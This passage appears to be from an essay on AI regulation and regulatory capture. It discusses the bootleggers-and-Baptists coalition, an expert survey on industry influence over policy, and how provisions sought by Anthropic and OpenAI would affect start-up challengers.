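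In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that open-weights advocates would accuse a bill of killing open source even if it imposed expensive restrictions on closed laboratories and none on open models. He thinks no law can both address catastrophic risk and guarantee that anyone may publish any model. That seems logically right, but investors can still reasonably ask how a future regulator might use its powers, particularly if it can change the thresholds.

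### Bootleggers, Baptists and the experts' view

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of coalition in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from it because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it in public.

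The American Conservative applies this idea to Anthropic, but a single AI company can be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Opponents of the rules are a similar mix, including advocates of open science and chip sellers. Yandle's account doesn't imply that a rule with self-interested supporters is bad, since a ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness as well as enrich bootleggers.

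*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the industry's control of information. Seven thought policymakers deferred to the industry because of its high status, and seven mentioned its influence over the media.

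These experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. That is almost the opposite of the fear that incumbents will secure a burdensome licensing requirement. The interviews show what 17 people believed in 2024, not how often each method works, but they are a reminder that an industry can capture policy by keeping rules away.

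### Why motive says little about effect

Suppose you think a proposed licence has a 50% chance of entrenching incumbents. You think an incumbent is 60% likely to support the licence if the licence would entrench incumbents, and 40% likely if it wouldn't, since some incumbents worry about safety. Learning that one incumbent supports the licence should raise your estimate to 60%. If another, equally well informed, then opposes it, your estimate should return to 50%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make a company's support decisive.

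OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, a bill that its critics said would favour the largest companies. Their opposition is only weak evidence that it wouldn't have, because incumbents can oppose a rule that would hurt them even if it would hurt their challengers more. The bill could have exposed the three companies to liability, and Meta also had open-weight releases to protect.

The provisions themselves are better evidence:

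| Provision | Who asked for it | Likely effect on challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties above $1 billion in research spending, whatever the revenue | Anthropic | Bad for the best-funded start-ups, no effect on the rest |
| Power to block a model | Anthropic | Bad for a company with one product, if it is above the threshold |
| Penalties that grow with global revenue | Anthropic | Good, since incumbents would face larger ones |
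| Release allowed if the evaluator misses its deadline | OpenAI | Good |
| No federal use of unevaluated frontier systems | OpenAI | Bad until the newcomer gets its evaluation |
| Federal law in place of state safety laws | OpenAI | Good for costs, but bad if the federal revenue exemption is smaller |
| Tighter chip export controls | Anthropic and OpenAI | Bad for Chinese challengers, perhaps good for American ones |
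| Action against distillation | Anthropic | Bad for challengers that learn from the leaders' models |

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's requests look like a consistent attempt to keep challengers out. Some of Anthropic's would clearly burden challengers, but its proposed revenue-based penalties and its opposition to broad preemption would be odd choices if its only aim were to protect itself from competition. OpenAI's lighter scheme would generally be easier for both newcomers and OpenAI to comply with.

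Companies that lobby in their own interest can even help their challengers. For example, the industry's pressure to amend New York's RAISE Act left start-ups with little revenue better off.

The spending test is the provision in Anthropic's proposals that most deserves scrutiny. It has a legitimate purpose, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Anthropic could propose keeping basic reporting for such a laboratory and applying the evaluator requirement and the power to block further releases only above $500 million in revenue. That would spare the start-ups most likely to challenge Anthropic, but nobody outside the laboratory would check a dangerous model that earns nothing.
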